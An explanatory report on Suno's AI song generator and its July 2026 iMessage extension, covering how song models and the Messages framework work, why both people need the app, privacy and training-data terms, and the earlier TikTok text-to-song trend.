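# Suno's AI Song Generator in iMessage

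## Suno and how it turns a prompt into a song

Suno is an AI music company. Its software turns a prompt, such as a few typed words or a voice recording, into a complete song with singing and instruments. On 15 July 2026, the company released an iMessage extension, a small app that runs inside Apple's Messages app and lets iPhone users make and send songs within a conversation. Each clip lasts roughly 30 seconds. A song model, an AI system trained to turn lyrics and a style into audio, generates the music and singing.

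Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder and chief executive, moved into music after a doctorate in physics, and at first he did not think the product was possible. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, he recalled an early estimate that good generated music was a couple of orders of magnitude out of reach. The founders set out to analyse sound instead, then switched to generating it when they found they could compress audio much further than expected. They first released Suno to the public as a Discord bot. A web version followed at the end of 2023 and drew 90 per cent of the traffic within five days. Suno released an iPhone app in July 2024, according to its blog.

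Suno was reported to have more than 2 million paying subscribers and to produce 7 million songs a day in both *Suno now lets iPhone users generate songs directly in iMessage* (Mendes), published on the day of the release, and *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music* (Lazarus, 2026), published two days later. Both figures were older than the release. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* dates the subscriber figure to February 2026, and The Statesman dates the song figure to September 2025. Suno's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its running subscriptions, rose from $140 million at the end of that September to $300 million by February. Daily output in July was therefore probably well above 7 million songs, though no published count confirms it. The February revenue equals about $150 a year per subscriber, or $12.50 a month, which suggests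 that most subscribers have the cheaper of the two paid plans.

On 3 June 2026, six weeks before the launch, Shulman (2026) announced in *The Next Chapter for Suno* that the company had raised over $400 million in a round led by the investment firm Bond Capital. The round valued Suno at $5.4 billion, including the new money. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno raises over $400 million, pushing valuation to $5.4 billion* puts the valuation at the previous round, in November 2025, at $2.45 billion. Shulman's announcement already mentioned families who were turning text threads, group chats and inside jokes into songs.

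Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures, one of the investors, described the typical use to Lazarus as "single-player", meaning that people make songs because they enjoy it and need no audience. Shulman told Sequoia Capital much the same, and added that 90 per cent of Suno's users create something on any given day. But he also said he wanted to make Suno more social over the next twelve months. He suggested that he might one day send a friend a song template, which the friend would rework and send back. The iMessage extension is a fairly direct step in that direction.

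### Free and paid plans

Suno measures usage in credits, and each song uses five. Suno's *What type of plan do I have?* lists three plans, and its App Store listing gives the prices for subscribing on an iPhone.

| Plan | Monthly price on iPhone | Credits | Songs | Best song model in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (free) | $0 | 50 a day | 10 a day | v4.5-all |
| Pro | $10 | 2,500 a month | up to 500 a month | v5.5 |
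| Premier | $30 | 10,000 a month | up to 2,000 a month | v5.5 |

Subscribers who use up their monthly credits still get up to 50 a day and can buy more, which free users cannot do. Free users also wait in a shared queue and may not use their songs commercially, under the terms in Suno's *Start making music for free* (June 2026).

The models in the last column affect how a song sounds. Suno gave paying users the stronger v5 in September 2025 and later introduced v4.5-all as a free model for everyone. It released v5.5 on 26 March 2026. According to Suno's *What's New*, v5.5 brought richer arrangements, sharper vocals and three features: Voices, which lets people sing on their songs in their own recorded voice; Custom Models, which adapts v5.5 to a musician's style from at least six uploaded tracks; and My Taste, which learns a user's favourite genres and moods. Suno's *Spring Sale*, from April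 2026, has the same division between v4.5-all and v5.5 as the June terms, and the v6 models replaced both only in September. So when the extension launched, free and paid accounts had different song models.

### What Suno has disclosed about its song models

Suno has not published the design of any of these models. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) notes that Suno and its rival Udio both demonstrated full songs without publishing a technical report. Shulman's public descriptions and Bark, an open model that Suno released in 2023, give some clues about the design.

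In the Sequoia Capital interview, Shulman explained how Suno handles a request for an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip. Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, write lyrics about the road trip. Suno's software also expands "1990s hip-hop" into a more detailed set of style cues. The song model then turns the lyrics and cues into audio.

He said the song model has no built-in notion of the twelve tones of Western music, no list of instruments, and no separation of voice from accompaniment. Suno's engineers feared that building in such knowledge would limit the output, because a model restricted to twelve tones could never produce any others. They instead treated music as a sound wave measured 48,000 times a second and looked for an efficient way to compress it.

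Suno chose to generate the compressed sound by autoregression, which means producing it piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. The alternative was diffusion, which starts from random noise and cleans up a whole passage at once. Diffusion gave Suno's competitors crisper audio, but mostly in clips of 10 or 12 seconds, and Suno wanted whole songs. Shulman conceded that for a long time anyone could recognise a Suno song within a second by its poor sound. He also said that the models are "pretty small", partly so that they deliver music sooner.

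Those remarks come from a chief executive on a podcast, and he was describing a decision to use autoregression made some years earlier. They don't rule out a later model that combines both methods.

Bark is better documented, but it is a different product. It generates speech in many languages, along with some music, background noise, laughter and sighs. A copy of its model card on Hugging Face describes a chain of three transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The first turns text into semantic tokens, numbers that capture roughly what the listener should hear. The second turns those into coarse audio tokens. Each audio token is a number that represents a tiny slice of compressed sound, and a model can predict these numbers much as a language model predicts words. The third transformer adds finer audio tokens, and a decoder then rebuilds the sound. Each transformer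 came in two sizes, with 80 million or 300 million parameters, far smaller than current language models. Suno's *Bark* credits the audio compression to Meta's EnCodec and names Google's AudioLM as a source of closely related methods.

So in 2023 Suno's engineers knew how to build a chain of small models that predict audio tokens, which fits Shulman's account well. Suno has not said publicly whether v4.5-all or v5.5 was developed from Bark.

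### The steps in an open song model

Suno keeps the details of its models private, but the developers of several open song models have published theirs. *YuE* (2025), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the research group MAP, describes a model that generates songs of up to five minutes from lyrics. *YuE2* (2026) describes its successor. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) and *HeartMuLa* (2026) document two others. The designs differ, but the steps come in roughly the same order.

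In ACE-Step 1.5, a language model first expands a vague request into a specification with lyrics, a written description of the sound, the tempo, key and duration, and the order of the sections. If the user supplies lyrics, the model can tidy and arrange those instead of writing new ones. The model then generates a rough outline of the audio as a short series of codes.

YuE2 goes further and writes a score, with melody, chords, key and metre in a text notation for music. Its developers had the same trained model generate songs with and without a score, and asked experts to compare them. On overall quality, the experts preferred the songs with a score in 49.3 per cent of judgements and those without in 34.6 per cent, and the rest were ties. Nothing Shulman has described resembles a score, and his objection to twelve fixed tones is some reason to doubt that Suno uses one.

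The second ingredient is a compact form of sound for the model to work with. A recording is a list of tens of thousands of numbers for every second, and a model that predicted them one at a time would need far too many steps. Developers therefore first train a codec on real recordings. A codec has an encoder that shrinks sound into a short sequence and a decoder that rebuilds sound from it.

The encoder cuts the recording into frames, a fixed number per second, and turns each frame into a set of numbers, *e*. It then finds the closest match, *c*₁, in a codebook, which is a numbered table of patterns the codec learned in training. One match is only a rough description, so the encoder takes the remaining error, *e* − *c*₁, and finds its closest match, *c*₂, in a second codebook. A third codebook handles *e* − *c*₁ − *c*₂, and so on. The position of each match in its codebook is one audio token.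 Modrzejewski and colleagues compare these successive matches to a sketch followed by finer and finer corrections. Without the last corrections, the sound is coarser but still recognisable.

Some systems keep the compressed sound as continuous values instead of rounding it to table entries. ACE-Step 1.5's codec turns each second of stereo audio, with 48,000 samples per channel, into 25 frames of 64 values each, so one frame covers 1,920 samples per channel.

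With the codec in place, the song model can generate a new sequence. YuE does this the way a language model writes text. It treats the probability of a whole song as a product,

p(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = p(*x*₁) × p(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × p(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁),

where each *x* is an audio token and every factor also depends on the lyrics and the style. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random from among the 50 likeliest. Because of that draw, the same prompt yields a different song each time. To keep the song close to the prompt, the software computes the probabilities twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two.

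Singing makes the task harder. YuE's developers compressed and rebuilt ordinary recordings, then ran lyric-transcription software on the results. The software got more words wrong than it did with the originals, especially in metal, where the band tends to drown out the singer. The developers therefore gave each frame two tokens, one for the voice and one for the accompaniment, which the model predicts in turn. A second, smaller model then fills in the finer codebooks. Suno apparently uses a different method, if Shulman is right that its models do not distinguish voice from instruments.

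ACE-Step 1.5 and YuE2 use a different kind of model for the fine detail. After the outline is written, a diffusion model (or a close relative, a flow-matching model) starts with random noise as long as the whole song and reshapes it over several passes until it fits the lyrics, style and outline. ACE-Step 1.5 reduced the number of passes from 50 to 8. Modrzejewski and colleagues call such designs planner-renderer hybrids and say their weakness is that the renderer trains on clean outlines taken from real songs, but has to generate from the planner's outlines, including any mistakes in them.

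Finally, the decoder turns the compact sequence into a sound wave, a step that can also reduce quality. YuE's decoder, for example, produces only 16,000 samples a second, so an extra network has to add the high frequencies.

Many developers then train the finished model further on listeners' preferences, because people can recognise a dull melody or a garbled lyric more easily than they can define one in a formula. Modrzejewski and colleagues counted 11 such cases among 25 song systems that first appeared in 2025 and 2026. Shulman considers this Suno's great advantage, since millions of users supply the preferences. A Suno feature called Listen & Rank gave free credits to people who rated other users' clips.

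How much of this applies to Suno has to be inferred. Shulman's account supports the view that Suno gets lyrics from a language model, compresses audio heavily and generates it autoregressively. It does not establish whether the compressed form consists of audio tokens from stacked codebooks, as in Bark and YuE, how many tokens there are per second, or whether a separate model adds the fine detail. Quality comparisons provide a little more evidence. In a blind test by Gong and colleagues, people chose between pairs of songs, and ACE-Step 1.5 ranked between Suno's v4.5 and v5. Suno's v5 still followed lyrics and style descriptions more closely, even according to scoring models built by ACE-Step's developers. In the tests for *YuE2*, experts preferred its songs to those of v4.5 and split almost evenly between it and v5, though YuE2 had the advantage of submitting the best of eight attempts.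 Published methods can therefore reach about the level of v4.5 or v5. Suno need not use a wholly different technique, but several published designs would explain its results equally well.

### Thirty seconds of sound as audio tokens

An iMessage clip lasts 30 seconds. Before compression, a stereo recording of that length contains 2 × 44,100 × 30 = 2,646,000 values, because each of its two channels has 44,100 samples a second, the compact disc standard.

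HeartMuLa's codec divides sound into 12.5 frames a second and describes each frame with one token from each of 8 codebooks. That makes 100 tokens a second, or 3,000 for the 30 seconds, so each token replaces 882 of the original values. The codec requires 48,000 samples a second, so software would first have to convert the recording, but the number of tokens depends only on its duration. Each codebook has 8,192 entries, so a token takes 13 bits and all 3,000 take 39,000 bits, or less than 5 kilobytes. The same 30 seconds on a compact disc, at 16 bits per value, takes up more than a thousand times as much space.

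MusicGen, an instrumental model that Meta released in 2023 and that Modrzejewski and colleagues use as their worked example, needs twice as many tokens as HeartMuLa, even for mono sound. The planner-renderer hybrids need far fewer because their tokens carry only part of the information.

| Model | Tokens per second | 30-second clip | 3-minute song | What the tokens carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen | 50 × 4 = 200 | 6,000 | 36,000 | the full sound, in mono |
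| HeartMuLa | 12.5 × 8 = 100 | 3,000 | 18,000 | the full sound, in stereo |
| YuE, first stage | 50 × 2 = 100 | 3,000 | 18,000 | a coarse version of voice and accompaniment |
| YuE2 | 25 × 1 = 25 | 750 | 4,500 | the musical content, without the acoustic detail |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 150 | 900 | an outline for the diffusion model |

In every row, the clip needs a sixth as many tokens as a three-minute song, which is about the average length Shulman gives. An autoregressive model generates tokens in sequence, so the waiting time grows roughly in proportion to their number. Developers can shorten the wait by having the model predict several tokens per step. MusicGen predicts one token from each of its four codebooks at every step, with each codebook running one step behind the last, so its 6,000 tokens take 1,503 steps. But a song six times as long still takes about six times as many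 steps.

Each step also takes more computation as the song gets longer. To predict a token, a transformer compares the current position with all the earlier ones. At 100 tokens a second, the clip requires about 4.5 million comparisons and the three-minute song about 162 million, 36 times as many. Much of the other work per token stays the same regardless of the song's length, so the song takes between 6 and 36 times as much computation as the clip.

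Short clips also make it easier for a model to follow the lyrics. When YuE's developers tried to generate whole songs in one run, the model began to stray from the lyrics after about 3,000 tokens, or 30 seconds at YuE's rate of 100 tokens a second, and failed to follow them at all beyond 6,000. They solved the problem by dividing songs into sections, most of them under 30 seconds, and repeating the relevant lyrics at the start of each one. A 30-second clip hardly needs this. According to Shulman, Suno's own early models stopped at 12.5 seconds and did not always sing the words they received, so its engineers must have met a similar problem.

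ACE-Step 1.5, which uses diffusion, works on all the frames of a song at once and renders four minutes of music in about a second on an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip. A shorter piece still saves computation, but a person waiting in a chat would barely notice the difference. Suno has not published generation times or costs for its clips. If its models in July 2026 were still mainly autoregressive, the 30-second limit would have saved much more computation and waiting time than it would with ACE-Step.

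## The iMessage extension: how it works and what it requires

Suno released the extension in an update to its iPhone app on 15 July 2026. Mendes reported it that morning, and Suno added an entry called "iMessage Keyboard Integration" to its release notes. The entry has three sentences of description and a list of five steps. The details about clip length, the required version of iOS and the need for both people to have the app come from the journalists who covered the launch.

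### Making and sending a clip

To answer a text with a Suno song, a user needs the latest version of the Suno app and an iPhone with iOS 18 or later, according to KNTS in *Suno now lets you create AI songs inside iMessage*. The user does not have to install the extension separately. Messages has switched on new extensions by default since 2017, as Bistolas, Chae and Lottermoser explained in *What's New in iMessage Apps* (2017), a talk at Apple's developer conference.

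In the chat, Maya taps the + button beside the text field and looks for Suno in the list that opens, alongside items such as the camera, photos and stickers. She can drag Suno higher in the list. She can also turn it off in the iPhone's settings, as Apple's *Use iMessage apps on your iPhone and iPad* describes.

She then types something or records her voice. Suno tells users to type their song lyrics, while KNTS tells them to enter what the song should be about. Suno's main app accepts either, but Suno has not explained how the extension distinguishes lyrics from a description. A language model writes new lyrics from a description, so Maya can't be sure in advance whether she will hear Tom's exact words or a new verse about dinner.

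In the main app, a voice memo can serve as the musical starting point for a song. Suno has not said whether a tune that Maya hums into the extension will appear in the clip, or whether the software uses only her words.

Next she picks a style, and Suno generates the song. It lasts 30 seconds, according to Engadget's *Suno brings its gen AI music gunk to iMessage* and Mangalam's *You can now generate songs in your iMessage chats* (2026). If she doesn't like it, she can refresh to get another version before sending anything to Tom.

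Once she is satisfied, she sends the song. Tom can play it without leaving the conversation and reply with a song of his own.

### How an extension works inside Messages

Apple opened Messages to outside developers in 2016 with iOS 10, giving them the Messages framework, a set of ready-made code for adding features to chats. According to Apple's overview, *Messages*, an extension can use the framework to show its own interface inside the Messages app, insert text, stickers and media files, and create interactive messages. Apple documents each element of the framework on a page named after the code, such as *MSConversation*, which covers the chat in which an extension is running.

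An extension has two main views, a compact one that replaces the keyboard and an expanded one that fills the screen. Users cannot type in the compact view, so Apple's *MSMessagesAppPresentationStyle.compact* requires an extension with a text field to expand as soon as the user selects that field. Maya could record her voice, choose a style and refresh the song in the compact view, but Suno presumably has to fill the screen if she wants to type.

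The name "keyboard integration" is slightly misleading. Suno's extension takes the place of the keyboard within Messages, but it isn't a keyboard that people can use in other apps.

When the song is ready, the extension creates a message object. Apple's *MSMessage* lists its parts, which include a web address (URL), a short summary and a layout that determines how the message looks. Messages shows the summary in notifications and in the list of conversations. The URL holds the extension's data. Apple's *url* gives the example of an order for a large pizza with cheese and pepperoni, with the size and toppings at the end of the URL. The recipient's phone passes the message object to its own copy of the extension, which reads the URL and rebuilds the order.

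A song is too big to fit in the URL, which Apple limits to 5,000 characters. Data written as text usually takes one character for every six bits, so the URL can hold about 3,750 bytes. Thirty seconds of MP3 audio at 128 kilobits a second takes 480,000 bytes, which is 128 times as much. Even the 3,000 audio tokens that HeartMuLa needs for a clip would not fit, because they take just under 5 kilobytes.

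Suno has not said whether its messages contain an audio file or only a link to the song on its servers. A link seems more likely, because Apple's *iMessage Apps and Stickers, Part 2* (Carter and Lottermoser, 2016) advised developers to store a group conversation's shared content online and put only a short token in the URL.

The extension can place the finished message in the text field, where Maya can add a comment before she taps send. Since iOS 11, an extension can also send a message directly. Bistolas and colleagues explained that, as safeguards, the extension has to be visible on the screen and each direct send requires a fresh tap from the user. Suno's fifth step, "Send your message", could describe either method. With both methods, Suno cannot send Tom a song unless Maya taps something first.

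### Why both people need the app

Engadget reported that the recipient needs the Suno app to hear the song. Mendes wrote that both users need the app, and called this a potential limitation. In its release notes, Suno simply says that recipients can listen directly in iMessage.

A likely explanation is that Apple's framework has two kinds of layout for an extension's messages. With a static layout, Messages itself draws the bubble from a picture or media file and a few captions that the developer supplies, so the recipient does not need the extension to see it.

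With a live layout, the recipient's phone runs its own copy of the extension, which draws the bubble and responds to taps. The extension must already be installed, because it does not come with the message. Lottermoser demonstrated a live layout in the 2017 talk with a countdown that kept running inside the chat. Apple asks developers to keep live bubbles simple, with buttons and taps but no typing. A small music player would easily meet those limits.

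Developers who use a live layout must also supply a static alternative for recipients who don't have the extension, as Apple's *MSMessageLiveLayout* explains. If Tom did not have Suno, he would probably see a picture and a caption with Suno's icon in the corner. He could also get to the App Store from the message. *Advanced Message App Extensions in Xamarin.iOS*, Microsoft's guide for developers who build iPhone apps with its tools, says that the sending app's name appears below the content and that tapping it opens the store. Photon, whose software lets developers send such messages, also describes directing recipients who lack an extension to that extension's App Store page.

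This fits Suno's requirement. If Suno uses a live layout, Tom needs the app because the player in the bubble is part of it. This explanation is an inference, since Suno has not said which layout it chose.

It also explains only part of the requirement, because Apple gives developers other ways to deliver sound. An extension can insert an audio file as an ordinary attachment, which Tom could play with no extra software. A static layout can also contain an audio file, and Apple's *mediaFileURL* describes how Messages displays the waveform. Suno could also have sent a link to a web page with a player. If Suno wanted its own interactive player in the chat, Apple's rules would require both people to have the app, but they did not require Suno to build one.

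Suno has not given its reasons, but a few are easy to guess. Tom needs the app anyway if he wants to reply with a song. Anyone who receives a clip and doesn't have Suno also has a reason to install it, and Suno wants more social use. Finally, an attachment would give Tom a file he could keep and pass on, while a player linked to Suno's servers leaves Suno in control of the recording.

The app requirement is most awkward in groups, because how the message appears depends on each phone's software. In a group of six, four people might hear the song while the other two see only a picture. KNTS considers the extension better suited to group chats where everyone is willing to add the app than to sending songs to any contact.

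The Mac may be an exception. Clicking an extension's message there opens its URL in a web browser, and Apple asks developers to make sure the URL leads to something meaningful. If Suno's URL leads to a page that plays the song, Tom could hear it on his Mac without the Suno app. None of the launch reports mentions anyone testing this.

### What the extension can read in a chat

Maya has to paste Tom's message about the table into Suno because the extension cannot read it. The framework gives an extension access to a message the user has selected only if that extension created the message, so Suno can open a Suno song that Maya taps. For any other message, the extension receives an empty value, according to Apple's *selectedMessage*.

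Users can get around this by copying and pasting messages, and Engadget reports that Suno suggests using a friend's message as a prompt. This is less work than taking screenshots of a chat, as many users did before the launch. But the framework has no function that would let Suno turn the last twenty messages of a group chat into a song with one tap, so Maya has to choose the words and paste them in herself.

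The extension has limited access even to Suno's own messages. Carter and Lottermoser gave the example of two friends who answer a question about ice cream toppings at the same moment. The extension can read the answer that the user taps but not the other one, so Carter and Lottermoser told developers to store the state of a group conversation online.

Apple also withholds the names, phone numbers and email addresses of the people in the chat. Instead, the extension gets an identifier for each person, a string of characters with no meaning on any other device. Tom's identifier on Maya's phone differs from the one on his own. According to Apple's *localParticipantIdentifier*, a user's identifier also changes if they reinstall the app or turn the extension off and on again. With these identifiers, Suno can count the people in a chat and tell that two songs came from the same person, but it cannot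 look up who that person is.

An extension can still display names. If the developer puts an identifier preceded by a dollar sign in a caption, Messages replaces it with the name from the phone's contacts. Tom could then see in a caption that Maya had sent him a song, even though the extension never received her name.

Suno may still be able to work out who is sending songs to whom. If both people are signed in to Suno and the message links to a particular song, Suno's servers could record which account made the song and which account played it. Suno's *Privacy Notice* (2024) lists media playback among the activities the company logs. Apple's identifiers would not prevent Suno from connecting senders and recipients in this way, though Suno has not said that it does so.

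### What stays encrypted and what Suno receives

iMessage uses end-to-end encryption, which means that only the sender's and recipients' devices can decode a message. Apple's *iMessage security overview* extends this to attachments and states that Apple itself cannot decrypt either. An attachment may pass through Apple's servers, but only in encrypted form, as Apple's *Messages & Privacy* explains.

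This protection covers what people send through iMessage, but not the prompt Maya sends to Suno. Suno generates songs on its own servers, as the shared queue for free users implies, so it has to receive her words in a form it can read. If she has pasted in Tom's message, the original is still encrypted in the chat, but Suno now has a copy.

| Data | Protected by iMessage's encryption? | Received by Suno? |
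|---|---|---|
| Other messages in the chat | Yes | No |
| Tom's message | Yes, in the chat | Only if Maya pastes it |
| Maya's typed words or recording | No, because she gives them to Suno directly | Yes |
| The message that delivers the song | Yes | Its contents come from Suno's extension |
| The audio of the song | Only the copy in the message, if there is one | Yes, because Suno generates it |

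Suno's privacy notice governs how the company handles users' data. The version in force at the launch was dated 23 June 2026, three weeks earlier. ConductAtlas' *suno privacy policy*, part of an archive of company policies, quotes passages from it. Suno collects the data in anything users record or upload, including voice recordings. It transfers the data of users in the European Economic Area and the UK to the United States and processes it there.

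ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that the June update was unrelated to iMessage and added the data protection firm VeraSafe as a contact for people in the EU and the UK. The archive showed no newer version when it last captured the notice, on 21 October.

Suno may also use prompts to improve its models. A clause in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* allows the company to use certain submissions and other content "to train and enhance the models that power our Services". Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, named after a California law, lists user content as a source of training data, along with information about users' activity, certain other licensed content and text descriptions written by language models.

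Tom wrote to Maya in an encrypted chat, but his message could end up in Suno's training data because she pasted it into a prompt. Neither Suno nor Apple has described any step at which he would be asked for permission. A joke about a dinner reservation is hardly sensitive, but people also text about medical news, quarrels and addresses. Maya can leave such details out of the prompt, and she can later ask Suno to delete her information, which the 2024 notice allows with some exceptions.

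The June 2026 notice permits Suno to process recordings from "certain voice-enabled features" to create voice models and generate audio. It also permits Suno to use biometric information for training and to disclose it to service providers. ConductAtlas' summary, written by a language model, gives a maximum retention period of three years after the user's last interaction. These terms clearly fit the Voices feature, but Suno has not said whether it applies them to a short recording made in the iMessage extension.

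### The claimed partnership with Apple

Interspace Music's *Suno Unveils Function for Making Songs in iMessage* reported that Suno and Apple had "partnered" and called the launch a major collaboration between two massive companies. It suggested that the launch could drastically affect music at large, given Apple's position in the industry through Apple Music.

The evidence for this is poor. Interspace Music says it based the article on a Suno press release, and it quotes nobody from Apple. Its list of functions, reproduced from Suno, covers text and voice prompts, genres, refreshing, listening inside the chat and worldwide access through the iOS app. None of these involves a contribution from Apple beyond the Messages app itself. Suno's release notes do not mention a partnership, and neither do the reports by Mendes, KNTS and Engadget.

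Suno did not need a private agreement with Apple to offer its iMessage extension. Apple's *iMessage Apps and Stickers* invites all developers to build iMessage extensions and submit them to the App Store. Apple reviews every submission against the same guidelines, so it must have approved Suno's extension, as it approves games and sticker packs. Developers can build everything the launch reports describe with functions that Apple has offered to all of them since 2017. The companies could still have a private agreement, but the extension is not evidence of one.

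### From Notes and Voice Memos to iMessage

On 4 June 2026, six weeks before the launch, Suno connected its app to two other iPhone apps. Suno's *Share from iOS Notes and Voice Memos* (2026) announced that users could share a note from Apple's Notes app, which Suno would automatically enter in its lyrics form, or a recording from Voice Memos, which Suno would attach as audio.

Both updates let people start a song from words or sounds already on their phones. In June, however, users still ended up on the Suno app's creation screen and had to share the finished song separately. With the iMessage extension, they can write, generate and send a song in one conversation. Suno describes the text typed into the extension as the lyrics, not just a topic, and the treatment of notes as lyrics lends some support to that description.

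Suno has since announced no changes to the extension, such as longer clips or an end to the two-app requirement. By 23 November 2026, it had added more than a dozen entries to its release notes, on subjects from playlists and albums to a daily song challenge, but none concerned iMessage. Suno added a slider for choosing a song's length after the extension came out, but only on the web.

Other updates may have affected the extension indirectly. Suno brought Voices to its iPhone app and let free users try it, but did not say whether recorded voices work in iMessage clips. The clips probably changed when the v6 models arrived in September, since an extension that relies on Suno's servers can switch models without an app update.

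Suno never said which model the extension used. The model may have depended on the user's plan, with v4.5-all for free accounts and v5.5 for subscribers, or Suno may have chosen one fast model for everyone, which would make sense for short clips in a chat. Since September, the equivalent model for free users would be v6-mini.

The cost in credits is also unknown. If a clip costs as much as a song in the main app and every refresh counts as a new song, a free user could spend the whole daily allowance of ten songs on a single message. Suno has been clearer about some other features, telling users, for example, that Hooks, its short music videos, cost no credits.

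Suno has not published any usage figures for the extension, such as how many people have tried it, how many clips they have sent, or how often recipients without the app went on to install it.

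## The TikTok text-to-song trend before the launch

Three months before the iMessage extension came out, people were already turning text messages into songs by hand and posting them on TikTok and Instagram, a practice that became known as text-to-song. The lyrics come from a real conversation, often with a child, a partner or an ex, and an AI model generates the melody, instruments and vocals.

It is unclear who started the trend. Upworthy's *Mom turns texts from teenage son into an emo ballad* names Marcus Leshock, a reporter at the American television station WGN, as one of the early prominent participants. Creative Collaboration's *Parents are turning their teens’ texts into AI emo songs* (2026), a repost of a Mashable article from mid-April, describes parents who set their teenagers' messages to emo and pop-punk. Many of these parents had grown up with the music, which treats small grievances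 as disasters and so suits texts about forgotten gym shorts or wanting Starbucks after school.

### Songs from two children and an ex

Justice Washam, a travel agent from Illinois, had the biggest reported success. She turned her 11-year-old daughter's texts into a song in the style of Avril Lavigne, and it reached 9.8 million views. Washam gained nearly 200,000 followers and earned around $4,000 in a month from advertising on longer TikTok videos. Drecksler (2026), in *Suno app downloads quadruple as TikTok’s “text to song” trend*, took these figures from a Rolling Stone feature.

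Mandi Mansour, a hairstylist from San Diego, posted her song on Instagram. In the video, she sits at the wheel of her car and sings along without looking at the words. In the lyrics, her teenager asks for fast food, admits to having already been told no, and then asks for ten dollars or, failing that, seven. The AI singer performs an elaborate run on "seven dollars", which Upworthy considered the high point. Upworthy also wrote that hundreds of thousands of parents had followed the early posters, but gave no source for the number.

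The British singer Ama made a song from an ex's text messages, according to Complex's *British Singer Ama Took an Ex’s Text Messages and Made a Song*. Many text-to-song videos show only the messages, but Ama laid screenshots of them over a video of herself mouthing the words. In the messages, the ex tells Ama that she reminds them of their grandmother. She replies that this doesn't count if other girls have heard it too, and the ex denies saying it to anyone else.

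Ama has released an album and several singles, so she could have written a song without Suno. The joke depends on the messages being real. RouteNote, a music distribution company, makes the same point about the wider trend, which by then also included workplace Slack messages and family group chats. It argues that the story comes from the original message and the song exaggerates it, so text-to-song works more like a social media filter than music production.

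### The effect on Suno's downloads

In April, Suno's US downloads quadrupled from one week to the next, and it was briefly the most downloaded music app in Apple's US and UK App Stores. Drecksler again relies on Rolling Stone for this. RouteNote reports the same fourfold rise and credits the trade publication Music Ally. Since RouteNote's article also discusses the Rolling Stone feature, the two accounts may well share a source.

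If the figure is right, downloads in the second week were four times the previous week's. Nobody has published the weekly totals, so the number of new users could be modest or very large. It is also unknown how many stayed. Suno's last published subscriber count predates the trend, so it can't show whether the new users paid.

Even without daily download figures, the trend is the most likely main cause of the rise. A text-to-song video shows viewers something they could do that evening with messages already on their phones. Other events could also have contributed. Suno had released v5.5 at the end of March, and an AI-generated song reached number one on iTunes around the time of the trend, according to TechRadar's *I turned my text messages into a song with Suno*. But v5.5 was only for paying users, and a chart hit gives most listeners little reason to install a song generator.

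### What the model adds to a plain conversation

For that article, TechRadar's writer tried the trend on a chat with his wife about dinner and a film. They wanted to order in because it was cold. She was tired after a long week and picked an old favourite to watch. He pasted the exchange into Suno with no other instructions.

Suno returned a pop duet in which two voices answered each other as the couple had in their chat, with the decision to order sushi as the chorus. Suno also added lines that neither of them had written, though he thought they could have appeared in the chat. He found the song a little repetitive and didn't consider it a hit, but it had the structure of a deliberately written song.

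A chat has no chorus, so the software has to choose which words to repeat. It also has to divide the lines between the singers. Text copied from a chat doesn't show which side of the screen each message was on, so unless it includes names, the software probably has to infer who is speaking from the words alone. The software also chooses the mood, which may be more playful or more sentimental when a user generates another song from the same conversation. TechRadar's writer advises people who want more control to keep the lines short, repeat the phrase they want as a chorus and specifically ask for a duet.

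The invented lines could cause trouble by changing what a person appears to have said. Nobody is likely to mind if the voice that stands for his wife in the sushi song sings something she never wrote, but one line added to an ex's messages could turn an awkward apology into a confession. Listeners can compare the lyrics with the original messages only if a video shows the messages.

How much the software invents probably depends on where the user pastes the texts, and Suno's instructions are inconsistent. On its web page about the trend, *Turn Your Text Messages Into a Song*, the company first tells users to open Advanced mode and put their texts into the lyrics, which should keep the song close to the original words. Further down, it tells them to paste the texts into a prompt box and add a style at the end, in which case Suno may treat the conversation as material for new lyrics. The iMessage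 extension has the same ambiguity.

### Making a song by hand and in iMessage

Suno's page explains the manual method for iPhones in four steps, using a conversation with "Mom" as the example. The method relies on Live Text, an iPhone feature that recognises words in pictures. The table compares this method with the extension.

| Task | By hand, following Suno's page | In the iMessage extension |
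|---|---|---|
| Get the words | Take a screenshot, open it in Photos, tap Live Text, select everything and copy it | Copy a message from the chat, or think of something new |
| Open Suno | Go to Suno's website | Tap + and choose Suno |
| Enter the words | Paste them into the prompt box | Paste, type or record them |
| Choose a style | Type it after the words, for example "emo ballad" | Select it |
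| Generate | Wait up to a minute for a full song | Wait for a 30-second clip, and refresh it if it disappoints |
| Share | Download the song, add it to a video, match the text bubbles to the singing and post the video | Send the clip |
| Audience | Anyone on TikTok | People in the chat who have the Suno app |

The extension saves the most work at the end of the process, where one tap in iMessage replaces the manual steps. Suno advertises the manual method as "Ready to post in 60 seconds", but also says that generating the song alone can take most of a minute. After that, the user has to open a video editor such as CapCut and time each message bubble to appear with its lyric.

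Copying a single funny message is quicker than taking a screenshot, but a screenshot may still be better for a long exchange because Live Text copies all the text on the screen at once. The prompt box on Suno's page holds 2,000 characters, enough for 50 messages of 40 characters each. Suno has not given a character limit for the extension.

The manual method also works with far more conversations. Suno's page mentions WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and Discord, and gives separate instructions for using Google Lens to read the screenshot on Android phones. A user could paste a WhatsApp message into the iMessage extension, but could send the song only through iMessage.

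The extension saves little work for someone who wants to post on TikTok. The usual video needs a picture of the messages and a sound file for the video editor, while the extension is designed to send a song to a chat. Suno's page offers song downloads even to free users, though Suno's agreement with Warner Music provides for limits on them.

Suno seems to have built a different shortcut for these people. According to Drecksler, its product team took about a week to develop a feature that partly automates turning text screenshots into songs. Whittaker's *Suno AI Is Becoming a Creator Platform, Not Just a Song Generator* describes Suno's first newsletter for creators, which promoted "Screenshot to Song" as a way to turn screenshots of text into lyrics.

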